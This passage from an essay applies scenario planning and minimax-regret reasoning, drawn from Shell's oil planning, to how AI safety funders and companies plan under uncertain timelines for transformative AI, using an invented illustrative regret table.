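Suppose a foundation expects transformative AI in 2028. It can spend everything on that case, for example on advice to the companies now in the lead, or it can divide the money between that and slower work, such as training officials and building institutions. The table gives invented reductions in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, and the regret from each choice:

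| Transformative AI arrives | Benefit of concentrating on 2028 | Benefit of dividing the money | Regret from concentrating | Regret from dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2028 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 years late | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 years late | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The concentrated plan has a negative value in the last row because people who have heard a false alarm may ignore the next one. To minimize its worst regret, the foundation should divide the money, which lowers that regret from 4 to 2. To get the largest average benefit, it has to consider how likely each row is. If the two late cases are equally likely, concentrating is better only when the chance of arrival in 2028 is above 60%.

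Shell's planners ruled out both delays. AI planners have no comparable grounds for ruling out a 15-year delay, so they have to take the last row seriously.

The method also has a weakness that mattered less to an oil company. If one row of the table contains human extinction, the regret in that row can be set so high that it outweighs everything else, and the calculation will always favour preparing for the earliest and worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor note that cost-benefit analysis with infinite values tends to give absurd results. Counting percentage points of risk, as in the table, avoids infinities but still leaves out other downsides, such as years of restrictions on a useful technology.

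### Where the comparison with oil fails

Shell's planners had decades of records on wells, reserves and barrels, and the exploration staff's estimates drew on experience of drilling. AI planners have no equivalent measure of how close transformative AI is or how hard it will be to make safe. When they use Shell's methods, they can make the same kind of argument, but they lack most of the data that made Shell's convincing.

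Shell's managers expected growth to continue in the business they knew best, while AI safety planners already expect an enormous change in AI, which many people doubt. Wack's criticism therefore applies only to what the planners assume about the world around AI. Having accepted one very unusual belief about the future, they may be more willing than a 1960s oil executive to consider others, but they may also feel that they have already done the hardest thinking.

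Shell had little influence over when oil producers cut supply, whatever it assumed about prices, but AI companies are building the technology whose arrival they are planning for. A company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to race helps make that expectation true.

Mistakes in AI safety plans may also be harder to recover from. Shell survived the embargo, and its managers revised their picture of the future within weeks. If a misaligned AI takes control of the world, planners may not get a second attempt. This makes it more important to test the picture beforehand, and explains why some planners prefer to concentrate on the most sudden and dangerous case.

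### Judging plans by type

The argument does not apply equally to everything people call an AI safety plan, mainly because many plans are essays that nobody has acted on yet. A nearcast that states its assumptions at the top describes a single future, but it is not an official future when it is published, because its assumptions are explicit and no budget relies on it yet.

A company's own safety plan is a harder case, because the company uses it to make real decisions. Google DeepMind's researchers named their assumptions about how AI works and said what would follow if one turned out to be wrong, so the charge of having an official future mostly doesn't apply to that part of their plan. It applies more to what the plan leaves to others. A company that expects to automate its research within two years should ask whether its staff, customers and regulators will still behave as they do now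 once that happens.

The second premise does not apply to proposals for international agreements, because they are meant to change the background. But they can still have an official future about something else, such as how many chips developers will need.

Plans for several worlds pass if somebody pays to prepare for more than one.

The charge is probably most accurate for the combined spending and hiring of AI safety funders, which nobody publishes as a plan. Each grant may have a sensible justification and still depend on the same picture of the future as the others. A foundation can check for this with the method Ramirez and colleagues suggest for companies, by asking in what kind of world each grant would be useful. Suppose 24 of its 30 grants are useful only if transformative AI is developed before 2030, at one of a few American companies, under a government that leaves those companies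 alone. That scenario is then the foundation's official future, even if its staff disagree about all three points.
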